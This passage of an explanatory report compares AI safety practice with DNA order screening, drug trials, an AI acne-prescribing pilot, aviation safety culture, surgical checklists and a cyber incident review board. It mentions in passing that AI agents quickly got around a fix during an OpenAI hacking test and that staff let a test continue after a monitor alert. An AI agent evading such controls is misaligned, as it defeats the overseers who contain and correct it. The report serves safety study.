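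Experts are expensive, and their share of the price has grown as DNA has become cheaper. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed an automatic check, with no human review, against a list they would keep up to date. It would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. After criticism, they withdrew the proposal within months. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026) still describes cost as a major barrier, though by one estimate checking a customer's legitimacy costs only £0.95 for each gene-length order.

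The table shows several tests of the checks. Epstein and colleagues describe the first two, and *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) describes the third.

| Test | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers ordered altered fragments related to the 1918 influenza virus (2024) | 36 of 38 companies supplied them | Companies knew that the orders came from well-known laboratories |
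| Researchers used AI to redesign dangerous proteins (2025) | Some screening software missed them; after an update, 3 per cent still got through | Tested software, not checks on customers |
| Researchers cut AI-redesigned sequences into short pieces (2026) | Two of four updated programs reliably caught pieces as short as 50 units of DNA; upgrades improved the other two | Tested software, not checks on customers |

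An industry group called the first test misleading, because its members had checked who the customer was and found a respectable institution. This is a fair reason not to read the result as a 95 per cent failure rate. But checks that rely so heavily on the customer's reputation give little protection against someone inside a trusted laboratory.

Companies had few legal reasons to screen DNA orders. In most countries the main penalties came from export law, according to Beal and Alexanian's *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2025). On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter American policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main points. Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must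 verify their customers and screen every order of at least 50 units with software that NIST has tested, and suspicious orders must be reported to the authorities. New laboratory machines that make DNA must refuse any job the software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Until now, suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

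The policy doesn't cover buyers without federal money or machines already in use. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, one of the researchers behind the 2024 test, welcomes the policy but worries that a supplier can't see what a customer is buying from other suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins says there are other ways to obtain a dangerous pathogen, and would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparations. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting in Science, gives both views and notes that NIST has no assured budget for the work. NTI wants Congress to pass a law that covers every supplier. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could also spread abroad, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

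*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen orders, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent screen and nine in ten of those catch a particular order, 72 suppliers in 100 would stop it. A buyer who could try three at random, with no penalty for a refusal, would still succeed 63 per cent of the time. Reporting refused orders makes repeated attempts riskier, because the first refusal may bring a visit from the police. Monrad and colleagues also want policies to leave bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

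### Trusted customers for AI

AI companies have begun to check their customers too. Since 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations for a government-issued identity document before they can use some of its advanced models in their own software. In February 2026 it started Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets people who have verified their identity do more security work with its models.

Anthropic restricted access much more tightly for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because the model was so good at hacking, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to help them secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

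On 9 June, about two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Access now depended on the request rather than the customer, much as a DNA company sells most sequences to anybody and holds back only the dangerous ones.

If other developers were about seven months behind, Project Glasswing could give defenders at most that long to repair their software before attackers got similar tools elsewhere. That time helps only if defenders make the repairs, so the number of flaws fixed would be a better measure of the programme than the number of organisations admitted. Small companies and volunteers who maintain widely used software also need early access, and a short list of organisations can easily leave them out.

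Requests to a model are harder to judge than orders for DNA. A DNA company can compare a sequence with a database, but a request to find a flaw in a program reads the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. The company can also hold an order for a day while an expert reviews it, whereas a chatbot's customers expect an answer in seconds. But a developer that hosts its own model can watch how a trusted customer uses it and cut off access the same day, while a DNA company can't see how its product is used after shipping it.

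### From a few volunteers to everyone

Drug regulators widen access to a new medicine in steps. In phase 1 of a clinical trial, researchers give rising doses to a few dozen people, usually healthy, to learn how much the body tolerates. In phase 2, they give the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to the drug or to a comparison group that gets a placebo or an existing treatment. The regulator then decides whether the company may sell the drug.

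Doctors also stagger doses within a phase. In 2006 six volunteers in London received a new antibody within about an hour of one another, and all six developed organ failure but survived. Regulators now expect researchers to treat one person first and wait before treating the next.

Most drugs fail to pass all of these gates. The trade group BIO studied drug development between 2011 and 2020 and found that 52 per cent of drugs passed phase 1, 29 per cent of those passed phase 2, and 58 per cent of those that remained passed phase 3. Regulators approved 91 per cent of the drugs that passed phase 3, so about 8 per cent of drugs that entered trials reached patients. AI developers often release models in stages, but they seldom abandon a finished model because of what they learned during a stage.

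Trials still miss rare harms. If none of the 3,000 patients who take a drug has a particular reaction, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 cases among 10 million users. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after approval. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new medicines that American regulators approved between 2001 and 2010, and found that 71 of them (32 per cent) were later withdrawn or given a serious new warning or a safety alert. Half of these actions came more than four years after approval.

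Incident reports work best for unusual reactions. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but heart attacks are common, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect the drug. A trial with a placebo group confirmed the risk in 2004, five years after the drug went on sale. AI may cause similar harms that no single incident report would reveal, such as making lonely people slightly lonelier. Developers could look for these harms by giving a new model to a random half of willing users and comparing the two groups over several months.

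A doctor may prescribe an approved medicine for an illness nobody has tested it on. Nearly every use of a general-purpose AI model is like this, since the developer can't run a trial for each one.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 comes closer to a trial because it covers one narrow use. An AI system from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes how oversight loosens in stages:

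| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

The gate controls how much a doctor sees. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so most mistakes should do limited harm. Utah already lets another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

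A hundred prescriptions without a serious error would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3 per cent. Five hundred would lower the limit to 0.6 per cent. Those limits are reasonable for acne cream but far too high for a drug that can kill.

Reaching the 500th patient also doesn't mean that the first 499 cases went well. Clinical trials define failure in advance, and a pilot like this needs a similar rule, such as returning to full review after two serious errors. The reviewers should also follow up with patients, because a doctor's agreement with a prescription doesn't show that it worked.

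The size of the weekly sample also affects how soon the physician is likely to find an error. If 2 per cent of prescriptions are wrong and the physician checks 20 a week, the chance of finding at least one wrong prescription is 33 per cent in the first week and 80 per cent within four weeks. If Nolla updates the model in the meantime, the count of patients should probably start again.

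## Safety culture and safety management

Safeguards depend on people acting on what they notice. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue after a monitor raised an alert. Safety culture is the shared habits that shape what people do at such moments. The term spread after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, when international experts looked for causes beyond the reactor and its operators.

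Any company can claim good values, so its culture is better judged by whether people report their own mistakes, stop work that looks dangerous and pass bad news to someone who can act on it. Even when bad news reaches that person, they may not fix the problem. Kroll and colleagues describe a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank which showed that rising interest rates would reduce the value of the bank's bonds. The risk department responded by changing assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales triggered the run that caused the bank to fail.

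### Honest mistakes and reckless ones

People hide mistakes if they expect punishment, but a workplace that forgives everything can't deal with someone dangerous. Aviation's compromise is "just culture", which European law on aviation reporting defines as not punishing staff for actions that fit their training and experience, while not tolerating gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. The FAA's immunity for pilots who report follows similar logic.

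In 1997, the psychologist James Reason set out questions for telling the two apart. Did the person mean to do what they did? Did they knowingly break a rule, and was the rule workable? Would colleagues with the same training probably have done the same thing? If so, punishing one person leaves the next just as likely to make the mistake. Many employers sort the answers into three groups, shown here for an aircraft mechanic.

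| Behaviour | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Takes the wrong bolt from a badly labelled drawer | Support the mechanic and relabel the drawer |
| Risky habit | Skips a second check that everyone skips when the shift is short of staff | Coach the mechanic and fix the staffing |
| Recklessness | Signs for an inspection that never happened | Discipline |

How managers judge a mistake shouldn't depend on its result. A mechanic who picks up the wrong bolt has made the same error whether a colleague spots it or the aircraft crashes. But managers find it hard to be lenient after a crash. The manager who judges the mechanic may also have left the shift short of staff.

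### Teaching the co-pilot to object

Co-pilots often only hint at their worries because the captain is senior. Crew resource management, the training that followed the 1978 Portland crash, teaches people to be more direct. A co-pilot might say, "Captain, I'm worried about fuel. We have 15 minutes left. I think we should land now. Do you agree?" Some airlines tell the co-pilot to take control if the captain ignores two clear challenges. Captains learn to ask for objections and to thank people for raising them.

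A 1994 NTSB study examined 37 major airline accidents in which the crew's actions had played a part. In 31 of them, crew members had failed to monitor or challenge one another properly. Captains and co-pilots usually take turns flying, but the captain was flying in more than four-fifths of the accidents, presumably because co-pilots find it harder to correct a captain than captains do to correct a co-pilot.

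There is less evidence about what the training achieves. A 2001 review of 58 published accounts found that crews generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour. The review could not establish whether the training prevented accidents, because crashes are too rare and airlines changed too many other things at the same time.

### Making somebody look for trouble

A safety management system makes an organisation look for hazards deliberately, before a crew has to deal with them. ICAO's standard has four parts, and American airlines have had to run such a system since 2018. Suppose an airline's flight recordings show that its pilots often approach one hilly airport too fast:

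- **Policy:** The airline has already made a senior executive answerable for safety and promised staff that they can report problems without reprisal.
- **Risk management:** Analysts find that controllers keep aircraft high until late in the approach. They judge how likely an aircraft is to run off the runway, and ask the controllers for an earlier descent.
- **Checking:** A few months later, they look at new recordings to see whether speeds have fallen and whether the earlier descent has caused other problems.
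- **Promotion:** Trainers tell crews what has changed and why.

AI developers could apply the same loop to alerts from their monitors. Its third part would have been useful at OpenAI in July, when agents quickly got around a fix.

A company can also document a safety management system without fully putting it into practice. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that many Boeing employees didn't understand the company's safety management system, although Boeing had documented it at length. The panel also found that senior managers and other staff saw the company's safety culture differently, and that some staff doubted they could report problems without retaliation. A 2012 review for Australia's transport accident investigators found few good studies of whether safety management systems reduce accidents, and little agreement on which parts matter most.

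### What airlines learned by sharing

A single airline may never see enough near misses to recognise a danger. In 1997 American airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to pool what they knew. Higgins writes in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that the members agreed early on not to compete on safety. Airlines still don't advertise themselves as safer than their rivals. Analysts search reports and flight recordings for patterns such as badly aligned approaches, and the members then adopt remedies voluntarily.

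The team aimed to cut the risk of dying on an American commercial flight by 80 per cent in ten years, and reported a fall of 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. Some of this fall would probably have happened anyway, because airlines were retiring older jets and the FAA had ordered devices that warn pilots of rising ground. The team had recommended those devices too, so nobody can cleanly separate its effect from the regulator's. Accident rates also fell in much of the rest of the world. Fatal crashes were already so rare that one more large crash would have changed the figure noticeably.

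Somebody also has to act on shared data. By the NTSB's count, helicopters and airliners came close to each other near Reagan airport more than 15,000 times in a little over three years before the January 2025 collision there, and the FAA held the records.

Higgins would like an AI counterpart to the aviation team, and a button in every AI product for reporting bad answers to both the company and this shared body. The button would collect useful reports from customers, but many of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened in companies' internal tests, so the shared body would also need the companies' own records. Several leading developers already exchange some safety information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Unlike the aviation team, the forum doesn't include regulators or unions.

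### Can good habits keep a dangerous system safe?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have disasters however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, but a control room light suggested it had shut, because the light showed the command sent to the valve and not its position. Operators cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted.

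Perrow thought such systems placed contradictory demands on the people running them. Those on the spot have to improvise when something surprising happens, but they also have to follow strict drills, because tight coupling leaves no time for discussion.

A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, thought that some organisations combined central authority with freedom for junior staff to act. In the 1980s they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a power company with a nuclear plant, all of which had fewer accidents than the danger of their work would suggest. They called these high-reliability organisations. A carrier runs mostly by rank, but a junior sailor can halt a landing. In one often-told case, a sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent the aircraft already in the air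 to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and commended the sailor the next day.

Both theories are hard to test. A follower of Perrow can say that any safe plant just hasn't had its disaster yet, while the Berkeley group studied organisations that were doing well and didn't compare them with ones that had failed. Scott Sagan tried to decide between the theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying the history of American nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental nuclear war, which favoured the Berkeley view, but he found so many close calls that he mostly sided with Perrow.

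Perrow classed research firms as complex but loosely coupled, since people usually have time to think when an experiment goes wrong. AI agents with network access reduce that time. His theory suggests restoring the slack, for instance by making an agent wait for approval before it connects to a new system. The habits the Berkeley researchers described may be harder to copy. Carrier crews land aircraft repeatedly and find out at once when something goes wrong, whereas a company trains a frontier model only occasionally and may learn of a fault months later.

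### How NASA got used to damage

Engineers designed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets so that hot gas would not damage the rubber seals. On the second flight, in 1981, hot gas damaged a seal. The shuttle returned safely, and the engineers studied the damage and judged it an acceptable risk. Seals were damaged on later flights too, sometimes more severely, and each safe return made the risk easier to accept the next time. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules, although many people believed they had broken them.

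On the night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA managers disputed the evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. All seven astronauts died. The engineers were right, but their charts left out the flights without seal damage, which hid the pattern. The official inquiry later found heat damage on all four flights with seals at 63°F or colder, compared with three cases in 20 warmer flights.

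Kroll and colleagues conclude that an organisation has to let people object and also agree beforehand that certain concerns will stop the work, so that the person raising one doesn't have to win the argument from scratch each time. NASA's managers instead asked the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe.

OpenAI's missed warnings before the July break-in look broadly similar, but a few weeks is a short time for a habit to form. Staff may have made their decisions without having heard about the earlier warnings, in which case the problem was poor communication.

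### Can a survey predict an accident?

Researchers usually measure safety culture with questionnaires that ask staff, for example, whether managers put safety before deadlines or whether people feel free to report mistakes. A 2010 analysis that pooled earlier studies linked the answers to injuries, but past injuries predicted the answers better than the answers predicted future injuries. Part of the link therefore exists because staff rate their employer's safety lower after someone gets hurt. Of the topics in these surveys, managers' commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor of injuries.

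A 2014 study compared survey answers from 63 American nuclear plants with the plants' records. Plants with better answers tended to have better records at the time, but the evidence for a link to later performance was weaker.

Most of this research measures workplace injuries, which are common enough to analyse but may have little to do with disasters. On the day the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, visiting managers congratulated the crew on seven years without a serious injury. They could not judge the safety of the well from a record of few falls and cut hands. Similarly, an AI company could have a low rate of rude or harmful chatbot answers and still contain its agents badly.

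It may be better to measure what people do. An inspector could ask how long staff take to respond to a serious alarm, how often they have stopped a test, and what happened afterwards to those who did. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese retelling of an essay by former OpenAI employee David Robinson, reports a delay of two and a half hours between a monitor raising an alarm about a model in training and someone stopping the run. This happened after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards following the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's rule for its most serious alarms now allows 30 minutes.

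### What outsiders can see of AI companies

Nobody has published a survey of this kind that covers the main AI companies, so the evidence comes from laws, published policies and former employees. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work has to rely on more general laws. In Europe, whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

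The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns to slow AI development, publishes an index that grades AI companies on safety. In the July 2025 edition, its reviewers gave Anthropic the highest grade of the seven companies, a C+, and gave no company more than a D for its plans to control very advanced AI. OpenAI was the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. A year earlier, journalists had revealed that departing OpenAI staff could lose their shares under their exit agreements if they refused to promise not to criticise the company, and OpenAI dropped the terms. Because the index is based largely on published documents, it would not have revealed those terms.

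Several people have left OpenAI with complaints. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team working on how to control future, more capable systems, wrote in May 2024 that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI disbanded that team the same week (Salib, 2024). Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that OpenAI later disbanded a second team, which studied whether the company and the world were ready for very capable AI.

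In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, saying that the team still existed and had leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The newspaper has not withdrawn its report.

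Both sides agree that senior people in existing teams now handle the separate risks. This could work well, because specialists sit close to the research and one named person oversees them. It could also diffuse responsibility, especially if a danger spans two subjects. It would help to know whether Jain can stop a launch or only advise the executives who decide.

Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October. He had led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that releasing products and then repairing them "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style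 safeguards* (2026) reports that he described his former colleagues as clever and well-meaning but too busy rushing from one launch to the next.

People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, and some evidence points the other way. OpenAI told reporters that it was tightening security in its research and working more with outside testers. In the week Robinson left, it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed its own safety tests. A good safety culture should sometimes lead a company to cancel a launch, but this cancellation is better evidence about one decision than about daily habits.

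### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the same week. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni defend their conduct and warn that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Although they had good reason to criticise the company, they say that before the dismissals staff could disagree openly and work closely with outside experts. They also mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on the pace of AI development.

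Wang's account reads like a case study in just culture. She had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting, and says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it. IT didn't, and the executive's messages stayed mixed with her own in her inbox. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes. If that is the whole story, she made an honest error and promptly reported it, and the remedy was to fix the inbox.

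OpenAI disputes the wider account. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes the company as saying that a thorough investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company also denied that the dismissals were related to safety.

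The two sides disagree about one of Reason's questions, whether there was a clear rule to break, and outsiders can't tell who is right. The three researchers say OpenAI was still writing its policies for working with outside investigators while they were doing that work. They ask the company to set out how staff may deal with outside safety organisations. That would be worth doing whatever the truth about the dismissals, because staff who don't know what is allowed will avoid some contact that is both allowed and useful. Airlines that pool safety data do so under written agreements.

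### Rituals that don't fit

Some people in AI safety doubt that much of aviation's practice will transfer. A checklist works when somebody knows the right steps, and people developing a new kind of model often don't. The sceptics also fear that laborious procedures that don't suit a company's work would weaken safety as well as waste time. Busy staff would start to skip them, and because nothing bad would happen at first, skipping safety rules would become normal.

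Kroll and colleagues warn against treating safety culture as something that can be installed like an operating system. They cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues knew the person was only playing a part. A company may look careful without being safer if it names an official critic who has no access to information and no influence over decisions.

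This objection is convincing for research itself but much less convincing for the routine work around it. Before a hacking test, someone can check that the machine has no route to the internet and holds no live passwords, that every task has a solution, and that a named person will answer alarms. These steps are understood, and OpenAI's test in July would have failed at least two of them. A surgical checklist similarly covers things like the patient's identity and leaves the operating to the surgeon.

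Sceptics of borrowing from other industries often make an exception for reporting and just culture, because neither requires anyone to understand how a model works. Training junior staff to speak up probably transfers too. Companies could also hire people who have managed safety in other industries. According to 华尔街见闻, Robinson never knowingly met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns.

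### Racing, and who is on board

Tight schedules can weaken a good safety culture. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the submarine USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 after the US Navy had cut safety work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner, though the exact cause of the sinking is unknown. Airlines can agree not to compete on safety partly because a crash at one of them frightens passengers away from the others. An AI company that delays a model for more checks, by contrast, may lose customers to a rival. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that AI developers should slow down together. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as saying that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. The extra time would also let staff investigate an alert before the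 next launch.

Pilots have another reason to be careful, because they are on the aircraft and skipping a check immediately raises the risk to their own lives. AI developers have a weaker personal incentive, even if they fear what they are building. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) quotes a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 as saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". But a developer who skips a check adds a little to a risk that everybody shares and that may be years away, while personally gaining the bonus or the rise in share price. Developers who expect a rival to build the same system anyway may see no personal benefit in caution at all.

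Aviation mechanics and managers usually stay on the ground, so the industry doesn't rely only on fear of death to keep flights safe. A mechanic signs for each repair and can lose their licence over a false signature. An AI company could similarly require a named person to sign that a test environment is isolated before agents run in it. The signature would mean more if that person could refuse to sign without risking their job.

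## What happened when medicine and cybersecurity copied aviation

Medicine and cybersecurity borrowed from aviation before AI developers did. Surgeons adopted the pilot's checklist, and hospitals in England and Wales began reporting their mistakes to a national database. Later, the US government set up a board to study cyberattacks much as the NTSB studies crashes. All three now have results, which are mixed.

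### A checklist for surgeons

Pilots came to rely on written checklists after 1935, when a new Boeing bomber crashed on a test flight because the crew had forgotten to release a lock on its controls. In 2008 the World Health Organization launched a checklist for surgery. According to *Implementation of World Health Organization behaviorally anchored rating scale and checklist utilization*, it was meant to remind staff of things they might forget and to get them talking to one another.

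The team stops three times. Before the anaesthetic, staff confirm who the patient is and which operation they are about to do. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon explains what could go wrong. Before the patient leaves the operating theatre, a nurse confirms that no instrument or sponge is missing.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tried the surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, including the United States, Tanzania and the Philippines. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The complication rate fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent, as *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* reports, and the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. In response, England's patient safety agency told every hospital in England and Wales to use the checklist by February 2010,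 according to *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*.

Ontario made its hospitals publish how often they used a surgical checklist, and nearly all reported using it almost every time. Urbach and colleagues (2014) then compared three months before the change with three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 100,000 operations in each period. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and complications hardly changed.

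The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ontario's figures are consistent with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise. This almost rules out the near-halving at the eight hospitals, but a smaller benefit is still possible. A 20 per cent fall would save about 140 lives in every 100,000 operations.

### Why Ontario's death rate barely moved

One explanation is that Ontario's teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks, as Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, argued in an editorial published with the study. Russ and colleagues (2015) later reported a similar problem in English hospitals, where observers saw teams go through only about two-thirds of the items on average. At least one team member was missing in more than 40 per cent of cases, and in more than 70 per cent the team didn't properly stop to listen.

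Patients seem to fare better when staff follow the checklist. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* links a checklist for heart surgery in Brazil to a 62 per cent fall in deaths. The checklist probably didn't cause all of that fall, because staff are more likely to skip a checklist in an emergency, when the patient is also more likely to die.

Another explanation is that the early studies were weak. The eight-hospital study compared each hospital only with its own past, so other improvements during those months could have contributed to the results. Most later studies have similar problems. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reviewed 13 studies and listed none as randomised. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* covers 25 studies with conflicting results. In one American study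 of 6,935 patients, wound infections after bowel surgery fell by half, but the overall death rate stayed at about 1 per cent.

A Norwegian trial is more convincing. Haugen and colleagues (2015) had surgical departments at two hospitals start using the checklist at different times, in random order, to separate its effect from any general improvement. The complication rate fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. The death rate fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, but the trial was too small to rule out chance as the cause of that drop. The checklist probably prevents complications when teams use it properly, but its effect on deaths is less certain.

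Another possibility is that the team's conversation matters more than the checklist. Neily and colleagues (2010) studied American veterans' hospitals that had trained their surgical teams in methods from airline crew training. Deaths fell by 18 per cent at the 74 trained hospitals and by 7 per cent at 34 that had not yet had the training. The trained teams also used checklists to guide their briefings, so the study can't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the checklist. But a nurse who has just introduced herself to the surgeon may find it easier to speak up an hour later, regardless of what is on the checklist.

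This explanation overlaps with the first, because a team that rushes through the list isn't having the conversation either. The eight hospitals had agreed to take part and had researchers helping them, whereas nearly every hospital in Ontario adopted a checklist under official pressure. A regulator that makes a checklist compulsory should expect a result closer to Ontario's.

### Millions of reports

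England and Wales set up the National Reporting and Learning System in 2003. Staff described each incident in their own words and chose its type and degree of harm from fixed categories. *Analysis of paediatric long-term ventilation incidents in the community* describes the reports as voluntary and anonymised. From 2010, hospitals had to report incidents that led to death or severe harm.

The system was very successful at collecting reports. *Mortality as an indicator of patient safety in orthopaedics* counts more than 5.5 million between 2005 and 2009. Other published totals are lower, but even the four million in *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* is well above NASA's total for fifty years of aviation reports. That article also raises the question of what anyone learned from so many reports, and cites long-term studies that found little evidence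 that care had become safer.

In 2016 Carl Macrae, who had earlier studied how airlines investigate incidents, argued that health services had put too much effort into collecting incident reports and too little into investigating them. Airline safety staff treat a report as a reason to investigate further, and they pick out events that are new or surprising, or that could have ended much worse. Hospitals instead encouraged staff to report everything, and took a large number of reports as a sign of a healthy culture. Gathering and sorting the reports left little time to find out why the incidents had happened.

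The arithmetic supports Macrae. If two people each spent ten minutes on every report, 1.1 million reports a year would occupy about 230 full-time staff before any investigation began. NASA's analysts can phone a reporter to clear up a detail, but nobody could do that here because the reports carried no names.

*Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis* examined a separate system at a Scottish hospital, where staff had reported 3,142 surgical incidents and graded 81 as the most serious kind. Of those 81, 31 reports lacked vital information and 19 did not meet the hospital's definition of the grade. The most common subject was a shortage of staff, which more reporting would not solve.

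*Sick Children Crying for Help* (2017) comments on a study of medical incidents involving children, in which "failure to follow protocol" was cited strikingly often as a cause. It suggests that supervisors may have written some of the reports as a form of discipline, to put an employee's mistake on record. Nurses would be less likely to report incidents if they feared this, or if they never heard what came of their last report.

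England's health service has since changed its approach. It began introducing a new database in 2021 and closed the old one in 2024. It also gave hospitals new rules for choosing what to investigate, which put more weight on how much they could learn than on how badly someone was hurt. This is close to what Macrae had recommended. A national team of investigators started work in 2017 and became an independent body in 2023, with legal powers to demand evidence and a duty to protect most of what witnesses tell it.

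It is too early to say whether patients are safer as a result. English hospitals still record several hundred "never events" a year, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, which the surgical checklist is meant to prevent. The investigators may also lose their independence, because in July 2025 a review for the government recommended moving them into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals.

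### An NTSB for cyberattacks

People had wanted an equivalent of the NTSB for computers since at least 1991, according to *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021). The report came out of a Harvard workshop where more than 70 experts discussed how such a board should work. During the workshop, President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board. Hackers had recently used SolarWinds software to break into about nine federal agencies and a hundred companies.

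The board's first members joined in February 2022. Biden's order had told it to begin with SolarWinds, but it never reviewed that attack. Its first review covered Log4j, free code that many programs use to record their activity. In late 2021 a researcher had found that an attacker could take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a certain line of text. The second review covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers. One of their methods was to have an employee's phone number moved to their own phone, so that they received the login codes texted to it.

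Tarah Wheeler, one of the Harvard authors, was unimpressed by both reports. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), she said their advice amounted to installing patches and using better login checks, which everyone already knew. She compared the board to crash investigators who conclude that the pilot flew into the ground and advise pilots not to do so again. A lawyer for the technology industry complained that the Lapsus$ report dealt with a group rather than an incident and repeated other people's recommendations. But familiar advice can still be useful. A task force at the US telecoms regulator cited the Lapsus$ report when it warned mobile companies about stolen phone numbers.

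The third report was much stronger. In May 2023 hackers linked to China got into the email of senior American officials by using a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins. It was the State Department, a Microsoft customer, that noticed the break-in the following month. *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024) quotes the board's conclusion that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". The board blamed a string of avoidable errors and found Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

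The board also got Microsoft to correct its September 2023 public account of how the hackers had probably obtained the key. Microsoft admitted to the board in November that the account was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until the following March, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Soon after the report came out, Microsoft tied part of its top executives' pay to security. The board achieved this without the power to demand evidence, but Microsoft had a strong reason to cooperate because it sells a great deal of software to the US government.

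### What the board lacked

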